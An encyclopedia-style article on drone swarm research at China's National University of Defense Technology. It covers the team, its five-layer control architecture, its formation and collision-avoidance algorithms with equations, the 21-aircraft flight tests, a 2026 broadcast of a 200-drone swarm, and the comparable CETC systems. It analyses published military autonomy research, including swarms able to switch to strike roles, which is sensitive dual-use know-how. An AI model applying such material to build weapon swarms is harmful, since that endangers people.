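# Drone swarm research at China's National University of Defense Technology

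## The university, Shen Lincheng and the swarm team

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT, in Chinese 国防科技大学) is a Chinese military university in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. One group of its engineers studies how to fly small unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) as a swarm, in which the drones exchange information and adjust to one another to carry out a shared task. Under Shen Lincheng, a specialist in automatic control, the group published its methods in 2019, together with results from outdoor flights of up to 21 fixed-wing drones, which must keep moving forward to stay in the air. The work reached a wider public in January 2026, when Chinese state television showed an NUDT test in which, according to the broadcast, one soldier controlled more than 200 drones.

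### A university under the Central Military Commission

国防科技大学's *2026 年博士研究生招生简章* (2025), the university's admissions brochure for doctoral students, places NUDT directly under the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The university does not report to a single service, such as the navy or the air force. It grew out of a military engineering institute that the PLA opened in Harbin in 1953. The school later moved south to Changsha and became a university of defence technology in 1978. Its scientific work is mainly weapons research, and the brochure lists supercomputers, satellite navigation equipment, hypersonic propulsion and laser gyroscopes among its achievements.

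NUDT also teaches civilians, and it planned 764 civilian doctoral places for 2026. It publishes the number of military places only on the armed forces' internal network. The professors who do the swarm research write for open international journals and also supervise military topics that civilian students cannot choose.

In July 2017 Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission, addressed what the brochure calls the newly reorganised university and asked it to train people for joint operations and to work harder on core technologies. The university's progress report for 2018, *“双一流”建设 2018 年度进展报告* (2019), still refers to the "new missions and new tasks" that came with the restructuring. Eleven colleges now admit graduate students, all of them in Changsha except foreign languages in Nanjing and electronic warfare in Hefei.

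The swarm researchers belong to the College of Intelligence Science and Technology, but their best-known papers list a different college. *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) and *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) both list the NUDT researchers under Mechatronics and Automation, two years after the reorganisation. *Distributed Framework Construction for Affine Formation Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists Shen and his colleague Wang Xiangke under Intelligence Science and Technology. Its biographical note on Wang dates his time in that college from 2012, five years before the reorganisation. The simplest explanation is that the new college succeeded the old one and that Wang never moved.

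TWZ's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones*, from January 2018, also supports this. It reported that Shen, who had earlier run an "Institute of Electro-mechanical Engineering and Automation" at NUDT, now chaired an "Institute of Artificial Intelligence Sciences". These look like loose translations of the two college names. None of these documents explicitly announces the change, so the link to the 2017 reorganisation is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If it is correct, the new college existed by January 2018 and the 2019 papers still gave the old address.

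### Shen Lincheng

Shen has spent his whole documented career at NUDT. According to the biography published by Li and colleagues, he joined the Department of Automatic Control in 1989 and received his doctorate in automatic control from the university in 1994. His listed interests are drones, swarm robotics and artificial intelligence. He has been on the editorial board of the *Journal of Bionic Engineering* since 2007.

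The evidence that Shen led the swarm project comes from a Chinese military newspaper. UAS Vision's *Chinese University Flies a Swarm of Fixed-Wing Drones* reprints a summary of a *People's Liberation Army Daily* article about a test in December 2017. The summary names Shen as project leader and gives the team's average age as 30. It came from East Pendulum, a blog that TWZ also used, so the two English reports count as one source for the posts he held at the time.

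He then took up administrative work at the university, either instead of his research or alongside it. *Key technologies for autonomous cooperation of unmanned swarm systems in complex environments* (Xiang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) lists Shen as a co-author. (The first author is Xiang Jinwu, not NUDT's Xiang Xiaojia, who appears below.) The paper's only NUDT address is the Graduate School, and its other addresses belong to two Beijing universities and a Beijing research institute, so the Graduate School must be Shen's.

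The January 2025 biography explicitly identifies Shen as a full professor and Dean of the Graduate School, his latest recorded post. NUDT's October 2025 admissions brochure, which the Graduate School issued, still lists him as a doctoral supervisor in intelligent unmanned systems, robotics and swarm intelligence. It gives no administrative titles, so it is unclear whether he remained dean after January 2025.

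### The colleagues

Six people, including Shen, co-wrote both 2019 papers, and both end with thanks to a larger "SWARM TEAM of the NUDT" for the work behind the flights. Civilian science programmes and a Ministry of Education fund for "equipment pre-research" supported the flight-control paper. "Equipment" is the normal Chinese military term for weapons and materiel.

Wang Xiangke is the group's main author on formation control, the problem of keeping aircraft in set positions relative to one another. He earned all three of his degrees at NUDT, finishing his doctorate in 2012, and was a visiting student at the Australian National University from 2009 to 2011. He is now a full professor with more than 200 papers. He was first author of the 2019 flight-control paper and of *Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field.

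His more recent work with Li and colleagues concerns formations that can shift, turn, stretch and skew in flight. In two dimensions, the positions of three leaders determine the position of every follower. When a drone joins, crashes or loses a radio link, the network of drones exchanging data has to change so that the leaders still determine every follower's position. The paper gives rules for repairing the network using only local measurements and no central computer, and tests them in simulation.

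Liu Zhihong was first author of the paper on the swarm's five-layer hardware and software architecture, and co-wrote the flight-control paper and the survey. The October 2025 brochure does not list Liu as a doctoral supervisor. Liu's present position is therefore unknown, though the omission is not evidence that Liu has left.

Xiang Xiaojia, the team's spokesman in 2026, was the last-named author of the architecture paper. The brochure lists Xiang's subjects as swarm perception and control, deep reinforcement learning (training software by trial and reward) and cooperation between swarms in different domains, such as air and land. Xiang also supervises the testing of unmanned swarms and the design of tactics for them in a separate programme, open only to military students, called "military intelligence" (here meaning artificial intelligence for military use).

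Niu Yifeng's connection is looser. Niu co-wrote neither of the 2019 papers, but works on autonomous cooperative control in the same college and, like Wang, supervises military students in unmanned warfare. Shen is not on the military-only list.

The group has at least one regular partner outside the armed forces: Li Zhongkui, a control theorist at Peking University who co-wrote the 2019 flight-control paper and the 2025 formation paper. He earned his first degree at NUDT in 2005.

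### What makes a group of drones a swarm

News reports tend to conflate several abilities that engineers distinguish. Suppose a drone is flying towards a balloon. Under remote control, a pilot on the ground sees the balloon and steers the drone round it. In automatic flight, an autopilot keeps to the height, speed and route set before take-off, and the drone hits the balloon. An autonomous drone detects the balloon, then works out and follows a new path without instructions from the ground. In a swarm, the neighbouring drones also receive the drone's new position and adjust their own flight.

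A single aircraft can combine all of these. Each drone in Liu and colleagues' design carries one processor for steady flight and a second, more powerful one for recognising targets, planning and coordinating with the others. Each also has a separate radio link that lets a person fly it by hand to save it if something goes wrong. The autonomous system does not use this link.

Autonomy and swarming also don't always occur together. A lone drone may make complex decisions, while one that does little more than hold its place beside a leader can still be part of a swarm, because its actions depend on what its neighbours do.

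Not all definitions require this dependence. A textbook chapter from Beihang University in Beijing, *swarm flight control experiment*, describes a UAV swarm as a system of multiple agents that carry out collective tasks "through various instructions". Read loosely, that would include a light show in which a computer has planned every drone's path in advance. Wang and colleagues make a stricter distinction. They write that in most earlier multi-drone flights, each aircraft followed a trajectory from the ground station and shared nothing with the others. They distinguish their own flights by their distributed control, in which each aircraft computes its own actions from its own data and its neighbours'.

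Drones on well-timed preset tracks can look identical from the ground to drones that coordinate with each other, and their formation may even be neater. If something disrupts the flight, such as a gust that holds one drone back, drones on preset tracks carry on as planned and the formation loses its shape, whereas coordinating drones can slow down or regroup. Film of a tidy formation is therefore weak evidence of swarming. Flight logs and footage of the group reacting to an unplanned disturbance are better evidence.

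Control of the swarm is distributed, but there is still a human commander and a hierarchy among the drones. In the 2019 flights, a single commander in a ground vehicle plotted routes, monitored the aircraft and sent high-level orders. Leader drones flew planned paths, and the rest kept set positions relative to their leaders. The aircraft controlled their own flight to hold those paths and positions. Engineers call this supervision "human on the loop", meaning that the machines act by themselves while a person watches and can step in.

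### Why wings make it harder

Much swarm research uses quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that can hover. Wang and colleagues write that fixed-wing aircraft are harder to coordinate because they cannot stop or fly backwards and because researchers generally have to test them outdoors.

The first limit is tight for the team's own aircraft, the Linyan. It has a wingspan of 1.8 metres, cruises at about 18 metres per second and can reach 25. Below about 8 metres per second it stalls, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. A Linyan that has fallen 70 metres behind a cruising formation can gain at most 7 metres on it each second, so catching up takes at least ten seconds. One that has run ahead can't hover until the others catch up, as a quadcopter could, so it has to fly a detour or slow down without stalling.

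Turning uses up the same narrow range of speeds. A fixed-wing drone changes direction by rolling to one side, and Liu and colleagues use the standard formula for how fast its heading $\chi$ then changes:

$$\dot{\chi} = \frac{g}{V}\tan\phi$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, $V$ the airspeed and $\phi$ the roll angle. At 18 metres per second and a roll of 30 degrees, the drone turns by about 18 degrees a second, on a circle with a radius of about 57 metres. If one drone flies 20 metres to its left and another 20 metres to its right, the outer drone must fly at about 24 metres per second, almost its top speed, to stay abreast through the turn, and the inner one must slow to about 12. A wider formation could not make this turn in line abreast.

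The autopilot also cannot control speed independently of height. Liu and colleagues point out that both contribute to the aircraft's total energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mV^2 + mgh$, where $m$ is its mass and $h$ its height. If a drone slows from 18 to 15 metres per second while its engine exactly offsets drag, the kinetic energy it loses lifts it about five metres. The controller must therefore adjust throttle and pitch together, on a light aircraft that the wind pushes about and whose exact behaviour is hard to model at low cost.

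Outdoor tests require radio links that work over longer distances. A team of 20 tiny quadcopters has flown in formation indoors, where distances are short, but NUDT's field experiments covered five square kilometres. Two kinds of link are common. Wi-Fi reached only about 300 metres in work that Liu and colleagues cite, a distance a Linyan covers in 17 seconds. Long-range radios reach more than 10 kilometres but carry only around 100 kilobits per second, which is enough for short position reports but not video. Delays also cause errors, since a position report that arrives one second late is off by 18 metres, or ten wingspans.

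The number of possible links also grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Twenty-one drones form 210 pairs that might exchange data, and 200 form 19,900. Wang and colleagues found that a separate connection for every drone was unworkable because simultaneous messages would overload the network, so each Linyan exchanges data with at most its eight nearest neighbours.

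## How the swarm is organised and kept in formation

An order from the ground station passes through five layers before it moves a rudder or a throttle. Liu and colleagues gave each layer a narrow function with fixed inputs and outputs, so that engineers can change one without rewriting the others. The top layer, human interaction, runs on the ground. The communication layer links the ground with the aircraft and the aircraft with each other. Each aircraft runs its own coordination, high-level control and low-level control layers.

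### From an order to a moving rudder

The human interaction layer shows the commander a map with the aircraft's status and camera data, and sends out short orders, such as to form up or to search an area. If the commander queues several orders, the ground station sends each one only after the aircraft have acknowledged the one before, and starts a failsafe procedure if it detects an error. Ordinary ground-station software has the operator supervise each aircraft's flight, which Liu and colleagues thought would overwhelm one person in charge of a large swarm.

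The communication layer sends orders up and short position reports down over a long-range radio with little delay. Images and video, for which delay matters less, use a separate link with a higher data rate. The layer also converts messages between the format an aircraft uses internally and a shorter one for transmission.

The coordination layer turns the mission into an ordered list of tasks for each aircraft. It forms groups, splits the mission into tasks, shares them out and reallocates them if two assignments conflict. For a formation flight, the main choice is which aircraft lead and which follow. Liu and colleagues suggest auctions or numerical optimisation for this, but do not say which method their aircraft used.

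High-level control turns a task into flying instructions. It uses the aircraft's own state, its neighbours' states and its camera output to plan a path for a leader or a position for a follower. From that, it works out the heading, speed and height the aircraft should have at each moment.

Low-level control receives those three values, along with readings from the accelerometers, gyroscopes and compass, and sends electrical signals to the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. It runs on a separate processor so that slow jobs such as image recognition do not delay the corrections that keep the aircraft stable. The last step converts the desired motion into control-surface movements, using a matrix specific to the type of aircraft. The upper layers can therefore control other types, and the team has flown a swarm that mixed fixed-wing drones with tilt-rotors.

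The commander chooses the formation and the route. The architecture is designed so that the aircraft choose the leaders, but it is unclear whether they have done so in flight, because neither 2019 paper reports it. In the 21-aircraft flight that Wang and colleagues describe, the engineers fixed the leaders' positions relative to one another, with 160 metres between successive groups.

### Why groups let the swarm grow

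The coordination layer has each aircraft share its status and make decisions within its own group. This keeps each aircraft's tracking work from growing with the swarm, as it would if every aircraft had to track every other. The 21 aircraft flew as three groups of seven, so each had six others to track. In a swarm of 210 with groups of the same size, each would still have six.

The limit of eight radio neighbours per aircraft has a similar effect. It allows 200 aircraft at most 800 two-way links, and doubling the swarm only doubles that maximum. Having only the leaders exchange path data also saves capacity.

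Some obstacles to enlarging the swarm remain. Information from a distant group has to pass through several aircraft, and each relay adds delay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the swarm depends heavily on the radio network, which they treat as a separate problem. A larger swarm also needs more leaders. Each group of seven had two, so at the same ratio 200 aircraft would need about 57, each with its own path.

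### Circling after take-off

The aircraft take off one after another and cannot hover, so the early ones circle while they wait. Wang and colleagues put them on circles of equal radius at several heights. Aircraft at the same height form an altitude group and keep a set angle between them, while the groups adjust until they line up one above another. The method is a form of consensus, in which aircraft repeatedly compare a value with their neighbours' and adjust until the values agree. Here the value is each group's mean angle around the circle, measured from north.

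Aircraft $i$ in altitude group $j$ aims for the speed

$$V_i = V_c - \frac{k_1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Gamma(\iota_j-\iota_m) + k_2\left(\varphi_i^{r}-\Gamma(\varphi_i-\iota_j)\right)$$

$V_c$ is the cruise speed, $k$ the number of altitude groups and $\iota_j$ the mean angle of group $j$. The aircraft's angle is $\varphi_i$, and its assigned slot lies $\varphi_i^{r}$ ahead of or behind its group's mean. The function $\Gamma$ converts any angular difference to a value between −180 and 180 degrees, so that 350 degrees ahead counts as 10 degrees behind. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the aircraft corrects each kind of error. The sum lines the groups up with each other, and the last term moves each aircraft into its slot.

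In an example with two altitude groups, the mean angles are 100 and 80 degrees, the cruise speed is 18 metres per second, and every aircraft is already in its slot, so the last term is zero. The gain $k_1$ is 0.1 metres per second per degree, an invented value. The group ahead differs by 0 degrees from itself and by 20 from the other group, so the average difference is 10. Multiplying by the gain gives a correction of 1 metre per second, and the group ahead slows to 17. The group behind gets the opposite correction and speeds up to 19. When the gap has shrunk to 10 degrees, the speeds are 17.5 and 18.5, and once the groups are level, both fly at 18.

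The example also assumes that 20 degrees is within the rule's alignment threshold, for which Wang and colleagues give no figure. The rule needs this threshold because it can fail when the aircraft are spread evenly around the circle. Three groups at 0, 120 and 240 degrees would each have one group 120 degrees ahead and another 120 degrees behind, so the corrections would cancel and nothing would change. So when the groups are too far apart, the aircraft use a different rule, in which one group serves as the reference and the others move towards it.

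The published method for assigning slots seems to contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues rank the aircraft in a group by how far they are from the mean angle, whether ahead or behind. With three evenly spaced aircraft, the middle one would rank first and have to drop to the rear slot, past a neighbour at the same height. They probably meant to count distances behind the mean as negative, which would keep the aircraft in their existing order.

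Radio delay also affects the circling. On a circle with a radius of 200 metres, a position report that is one second old places an aircraft about five degrees behind its actual position, and its neighbours then correct for a gap that does not exist.

### Leaders on their paths

Once the altitude groups are aligned, the leaders set off along their routes. Each leader fits a smooth curve through its list of waypoints and steers to reduce both its distance from the curve and the difference between its heading and the curve's direction. It adjusts its speed to keep level with the other leaders, so that they all reach their next waypoints together. A leader should speed up if it has further to go than its neighbours and slow down if it has less.

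The formula that Wang and colleagues print instead slows the leader that is behind and speeds up the one in front, if its variable means the distance still to fly, as their definition suggests. Suppose one leader has 502 metres left, its neighbour has 500, and the desired speed is 18 metres per second. On a straight path, the formula gives the first leader 16 metres per second and the second 20, so the gap widens.

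The team's more detailed account of the method, *Coordinated Path Following Control of Fixed-wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2019), suggests that the printed formula contains a misprint. In that paper, an aircraft flies faster the further it is behind the aircraft ahead. In one simulation, an aircraft at the correct distance flies along the path at about 16.1 metres per second, speeds up to 18.0 if it falls 4 metres too far back, and slows to 14.2 if it gets 4 metres too close. The paper confirms the intended behaviour but doesn't give a corrected version of the formula, because it uses the gap to the aircraft ahead rather than the distance to a waypoint.

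Leaders coordinate only while they are close to their paths and pointing roughly along them. In the same simulation, the limits were about 122 metres and 36 degrees, with a tighter combined limit for aircraft that were off in both distance and direction. An aircraft outside those limits returns to its path without adjusting for the others. Chen and colleagues proved that aircraft within the limits will settle on the path at the right spacing without overtaking one another, even with a minimum speed and a maximum rate of turn. They do not guarantee that aircraft outside the limits will avoid collisions, and they recommend a separate avoidance system.

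In a simulated test of the method, six aircraft had to spread out around a circle with a one-kilometre radius. All six came within the limits in about 25 seconds and then settled at equal distances. With an earlier method that ignored speed limits, only one of the six ended up on the circle.

In a more realistic test, four real autopilots were connected to a flight simulator. When each aircraft followed the one ahead all the way round the circle, the distances between them kept rising and falling, and more so with four aircraft than with three. Chen and colleagues blame the closed ring, in which every aircraft follows another, and a mathematical model that leaves out the time an aircraft needs to accelerate. The fluctuations disappeared when the aircraft flew side by side on parallel paths with one overall leader.

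### Followers in their slots

A follower needs no path of its own because it computes its slot from its leader's position and heading. If it is far from the slot, it flies straight towards it. Once it is close, it flies parallel to its leader and shifts sideways gradually to avoid cutting sharply across the formation. It changes to the parallel route at a shorter distance from the slot than it changes back, so small errors near the boundary don't make it switch repeatedly.

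Its target speed is

$$v = v_L + k_1 d + k_2\,\Delta v$$

where $v_L$ is the leader's speed, $d$ is how far the follower is behind its slot and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the leader is moving along the route. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ are separate from those in the circling rule. A follower that is behind speeds up, and the last term reduces the correction as it begins to catch up. The steering rule also includes the leader's rate of turn, so the follower can start turning with its leader before it has drifted out of place.

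All of this depends on fresh data from the leader. Wang and colleagues write that the system is "reasonably robust" to random delays, lost messages and failed aircraft, and remains stable as long as the delays have an upper limit. They do not say how long a delay the swarm can tolerate, and they leave detailed analysis of the follower rule to later work. Chen and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote Wang's paper, list delay, loss of communication and wind as problems still to solve for the leaders. The claim of robustness is plausible for brief interruptions but has little published support beyond that.

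Losing a leader is harder to handle. Any aircraft can lead or follow, and having two leaders in each group provides some redundancy. But neither 2019 paper explains how followers would detect that their leader had failed or agree on a replacement, and neither reports testing this.

### Changing formation and avoiding collisions

To change the formation, the leaders plan and fly coordinated paths to their new places, while the followers only need new slots relative to their leaders. Wang and colleagues assign these slots to make the longest single move as short as possible. If one assignment would move two followers by 10 and 50 metres, and another would move both by 35, the rule selects the second because its longest move is shorter, even though it involves more flying in total. The same procedure lets the swarm adopt a smaller pattern after losing an aircraft, or form a line to pass through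 a narrow valley.

Paths often cross during such a change. Each aircraft therefore predicts its own and its neighbours' positions over the next two time steps. It treats the risk of collision as high if the present distance to a neighbour and the two predicted distances are all below their respective thresholds. If the two aircraft have very different headings but similar speeds, it changes speed so that they reach the crossing point at different times. If they are close together on similar headings, it turns away. These commands override the mission until the danger has passed.

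In the 21-aircraft flights, the onboard processor assessed the risk and chose a manoeuvre within 50 milliseconds, during which a drone at cruising speed travels about 0.9 metres. Completing the manoeuvre and restoring the formation took up to 10 seconds, or 180 metres of flight. The aircraft's limited ability to turn and change speed therefore causes much more delay than the computing does.

To avoid obstacles such as balloons and quadcopters, an aircraft plots a series of safe points around the object and follows a smooth curve through them. Wang and colleagues write that both methods effectively eliminated the possibility of collision in their tests, but they support this with snapshots and do not say how many encounters there were. The method for avoiding other members of the swarm also relies on their reported positions. If an aircraft's radio fails, its neighbours can no longer predict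 its path from its reports and would have to detect it with their own sensors.

### Affine formation control

The 2019 method needs more leaders as the swarm grows, and its followers need new slots whenever the formation changes. The team's later work on affine formation control avoids both problems. Affine changes shift, turn, stretch or skew the whole formation. In two dimensions, three leaders can control these changes if they are not in a straight line. In three dimensions, four leaders are needed.

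If leaders A, B and C are at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), in metres, a follower halfway between B and C is at (50, 50). When B moves to (40, 0), the halfway point moves to (20, 50). The other followers' positions shift in the same proportion, so the whole formation narrows to 40 per cent of its original width without anyone having to send the followers new positions.

The followers do not need to see all three leaders either. Each link between two aircraft has a weight, and a follower at position $p_i$ moves until the weighted differences between its own position and its neighbours' add up to zero:

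$$\sum_{j}\omega_{ij}(p_j-p_i)=0$$

A positive weight $\omega_{ij}$ pulls the follower towards neighbour $j$, and a negative one pushes it away. If the equation holds for one formation, it also holds for any stretched, turned or skewed version, so the weights can stay the same while the shape changes. The weights stop working if the network of links changes, and Li and colleagues designed their repair rules for that case.

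A new aircraft joins by linking to three others within sensing range and computes the weights from their relative positions. An aircraft that no others depend on can leave, and its former neighbours then update their weights. If others depend on it, one of them takes its place in the network and the rest reconnect, provided they are close enough to the aircraft that the departing one relied on.

To remove a link, the aircraft adjust nearby weights until that link's weight is zero. This requires suitably placed neighbours. If there are none, the method adds one or two temporary aircraft, which Li and colleagues assume are on standby and respond immediately. In a real swarm, a radio failure might leave no time to bring in a spare.

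The rules for departing aircraft do not cover the failure of a leader, because they apply only to aircraft that joined after the original network was in place, and the leaders belong to that network. If one of the three leaders fails, the remaining two do not fully determine the formation's shape.

The repairs need little computing. Li and colleagues built a network for 200 aircraft in 1.3 seconds on a laptop. An earlier method, which optimised the whole network at once, took more than 12 minutes for seven aircraft. Their flight simulation began with only six fixed-wing drones, moving in two dimensions. The group dropped two links, took in two more aircraft and then lost three, and the remaining drones returned to formation each time.

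*Hierarchical control method for affine formation of fixed-wing UAV swarm* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025; journal issue 2026) combines this approach with the earlier work on leaders. Several leaders follow coordinated paths, their formation determines the positions that the followers track, and further rules keep the aircraft away from obstacles and each other. Ao and colleagues report that their method avoided obstacles more often and brought followers into position faster than existing algorithms. They tested it in a software simulation, in which six drones flew without colliding, and released the code.

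## What the flight tests and demonstrations showed

The team's outdoor flights predate its latest theory. The first flight to attract attention abroad took place in early December 2017. Early accounts of it came from the Chinese military press and provincial television and included no measurements.

### The reconnaissance test of December 2017

UAS Vision relays a *People's Liberation Army Daily* article about "several tens of fixed-wing drones" on a reconnaissance mission over a set area. TWZ puts the number at about two dozen. Both reports relied on the same blog, but "several tens" would normally mean 30 or more.

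Shen said the team had prepared for nine months and sometimes made a hundred test flights in a day. In October it had flown a trial with only "a few" drones. He tied the project's goals to the government's timetable for modernising the armed forces by 2020, 2035 and 2050.

The newspaper credited the team with breakthroughs in perception, predicting behaviour and handling random incidents during flight, all at a test site with "rudimentary" conditions. The English summary gives no figures for these. According to TWZ, the drones flew some parts of the mission autonomously, but it is unclear which. A still from Hunan Television shows the drones' routes, but this is weak evidence of coordination, as is film of a tidy formation.

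The 2019 papers may describe these same flights, but this is unconfirmed. The team is the same, 21 aircraft is close to two dozen, and the journal received the flight-control paper in November 2018, eleven months after the test. However, neither paper dates its flights, and the missions match poorly. TWZ describes the whole swarm carrying out reconnaissance, whereas the 21 aircraft in the papers flew in formation. The team also made so many flights that it could easily have flown 21 aircraft on another day.

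### Formation flights with up to 21 aircraft

The research papers give measurements that the press reports lacked. In the largest flights, 21 drones in three groups, each with two leaders and five followers, formed rows, columns, a triangle, a V and a pattern called "Ba-Yi" ("eight-one"), after the PLA's founding day, 1 August. Wang and colleagues describe this as possibly the first coordinated formation flight, at least in China, of more than 20 fixed-wing drones under distributed control. CETC, a state-owned defence electronics company, had flown nearly 120 in June 2017, so the claim to be first depends on the use of distributed control.

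Liu and colleagues flew 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 aircraft to find out whether a larger swarm kept formation less well. They measured how far each aircraft was from its intended position and averaged the result:

$$E=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|P_i^{D}(t)-P_i^{R}(t)\right\|$$

Here $N$ is the number of aircraft, $T$ is the number of moments recorded, and $P_i^{D}$ and $P_i^{R}$ are the desired and real positions of aircraft $i$. The inner sum averages over the swarm and the outer sum over the flight. The error stayed near 10 metres at all five swarm sizes, which is more than five wingspans, or the distance an aircraft flies in about half a second. This is accurate enough to form a recognisable pattern but not to fly wingtip to wingtip.

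An average can also obscure a large error by one aircraft. If 20 aircraft were each 7 metres out of place and another was 70 metres out, the average would still be 10 metres. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the largest errors or how many flights each average includes.

Dividing the aircraft into groups should keep the error steady, and the flights support this for up to three groups. The flights show less about the radio network, because 21 aircraft may not have come close to its limits.

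Wang and colleagues report the errors from one 21-aircraft flight. The six leaders stayed within 10 metres of their paths and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the paths' direction. The spacing between groups was far off at first but gradually approached the intended value. The followers' errors also shrank "to small values", but the paper shows them for only one of the three groups and does not quantify "small".

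The target-tracking result comes from a much smaller flight, in which three aircraft circled a target. When a building blocked one aircraft's view, the others could still see the target. The conclusion of Liu and colleagues' paper lists target recognition and tracking alongside the launch, formation flight and landing of 21 aircraft, so readers could think all 21 tracked the target. The paper has no figures for how often the aircraft recognised the target correctly or how accurately they located it.

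### Launch and landing times

The aircraft took off one at a time, each after a ground run of about 20 metres. All 21 were in the air 110.43 seconds after the launch order, or about 5.3 seconds per aircraft. Landing took longer, at 21.71 seconds per aircraft, with a ground run of about 50 metres.

The whole flight lasted 1,257 seconds, or about 21 minutes. If that includes the last landing, bringing the swarm down took more than seven and a half minutes, which left about eleven and a half minutes between the last take-off and the order to land.

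Liu and colleagues compared their times with those from an earlier American experiment, in which a team led by Timothy Chung flew 50 fixed-wing drones. The Americans launched one every 33.5 seconds on average, so the NUDT launch was about six times as fast. The Americans had not published a precise landing rate, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from a graph in the American paper. The graph showed that landing all 50 drones took more than 25 minutes, and they divided 25 minutes by 50 to get 30 seconds per drone.

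The launch comparison is therefore the more convincing of the two, but it does not isolate the effect of NUDT's software. Liu and colleagues credit their architecture, but the aircraft, launch equipment, airfield and ground crew also affect how quickly a swarm can take off. The American swarm was more than twice as large.

A much larger swarm needs a different launch method. At the same pace from a single strip, 200 aircraft would need about 17 minutes to take off and 72 minutes to land. The aircraft's nominal endurance is one hour, so the last ones would run out of power before their turn to land.

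### The broadcast of January 2026

By 2026 the publicly reported number of drones had risen to more than 200, but the evidence was a television report. The state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), presented the NUDT test on 20 January, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter. Many English accounts are based on a *South China Morning Post* article published three days later. NDTV and Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) carry the same agency summary of that article, and OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones* has the same opening lines, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

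According to NDTV, CCTV said one person "can control" more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. This statement does not establish how many drones flew in the test. NDTV describes footage of researchers following the live status of "multiple drones" on a screen. DroneXL, a trade news site, goes further and describes the footage as showing a single operator directing 200 drones.

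DroneXL uses the word "control" more carefully. In its interpretation, the soldier sets objectives and watches the results while software flies the aircraft and divides up the work. That fits the commander's role in the 2019 flights. One person could supervise 200 drones this way, but could not fly them all by hand if the software failed.

The drones could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. Xiang Xiaojia, the team's spokesman, attributed this to an algorithm on each drone and to "autonomous negotiation" between them. The 2019 architecture already included negotiation over tasks, but its published flights did not demonstrate this mixture of roles. CCTV also reported extensive training in simulators and real flights. This suggests the drones learned some of their behaviour from practice, whereas engineers wrote the 2019 formation rules by hand. None of the English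 accounts explains the training method.

### The vehicles and NUDT's part

The launch vehicle was called Swarm I. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, gives the vehicle's capacity as 48 fixed-wing drones. Four vehicles could carry only 192, so launching more than 200 at once would take at least five. The English accounts mention "multiple vehicles" without giving a number.

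More recent reports do not name the manufacturer of Swarm I, but older ones point to CETC. The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* covered a September 2020 test in which a CETC subsidiary launched drones from tubes on a light military vehicle. Tate (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, counted 48 tubes on the vehicle in CETC's footage and identified it as a modified Dongfeng Mengshi. Swarm I appeared at the Zhuhai air show the following year with the same capacity. Judging by that match, it is probably a version of the CETC launcher.

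The aircraft are harder to identify, as the reports name no model or maker. The drones are unlikely to be the 2019 version of the Linyan, which needed a ground run to take off. If the launcher came from CETC, the drones may have too.

NUDT's contribution was probably the software. Xiang spoke about algorithms, and the *South China Morning Post* attributed the division of labour among drones from Swarm I to a new "intelligent control module". The module may have been hardware, software or both.

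CETC had already launched 200 fixed-wing drones at once in a record flight, Yicai Global reported. The new claim was that one person could control that many. Two months after the broadcast, EurAsian Times (2026) gave a limit of 96 drones for one command vehicle in the newer Atlas system, and Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) attributes a claim of 96 drones per person to CETC. NUDT's figure is more than twice as high, possibly because NUDT was describing the upper limit of a research system, while the lower figure applies to equipment closer to regular use.

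### Jamming and the missing data

Xiang also said that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference. Drones using it could reportedly still plan their own paths and search an area together. This does not establish that their radio links kept working or that they could coordinate as well as they did without interference.

The 2019 swarm relied on satellite positioning and on position reports from neighbouring aircraft, so the effect of interference would depend on which signals it blocked. A drone that loses contact with its operator may still receive its neighbours' reports. If it loses both, it can continue alone but can no longer adjust to changes in the rest of the swarm. The accounts of the broadcast do not specify which signals the interference affected, how strong it was or how many drones were exposed to it.

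Later in the year, CETC said that swarms of identical drones can recover from interference by themselves, but it still listed jamming resistance among the areas that need breakthroughs (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). This assessment does not concern NUDT's algorithm specifically, but it makes a general solution to jamming seem unlikely.

The English accounts also lack the measurements needed to compare the test with the 2019 flights. They do not report how many drones were in the air together, how long they flew, how accurately they kept position, how many crashed or dropped out, or how often the soldier had to intervene. According to DroneXL, the test almost certainly took place in clear weather over mapped ground with few obstacles. This is plausible for a demonstration, but the site offers no direct evidence.

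The January test appears to be the latest that NUDT has made public. Liang's September article mentions two other swarm events from 2026, a demonstration of Atlas in March and a typhoon observation experiment reported in July, but no later NUDT flight. The article omits the January test, so its list is incomplete.

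## NUDT among Chinese military swarm programmes, and how Western analysts read it

For most of the past decade, CETC has shown larger swarms than NUDT, with hardware closer to military use. CETC flew nearly 120 drones six months before NUDT's reconnaissance test, and later launched 200 at once. By 2020 it had a vehicle-mounted launcher, while the aircraft in NUDT's 2019 papers still needed a ground run to take off.

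### CETC and the Atlas system

CETC's current system, Atlas, consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Swarm-2 first appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, and CCTV broadcast the first demonstration of the full system on 25 March 2026. One launcher holds 48 drones, and one command vehicle can manage 96, the capacity of two launchers.

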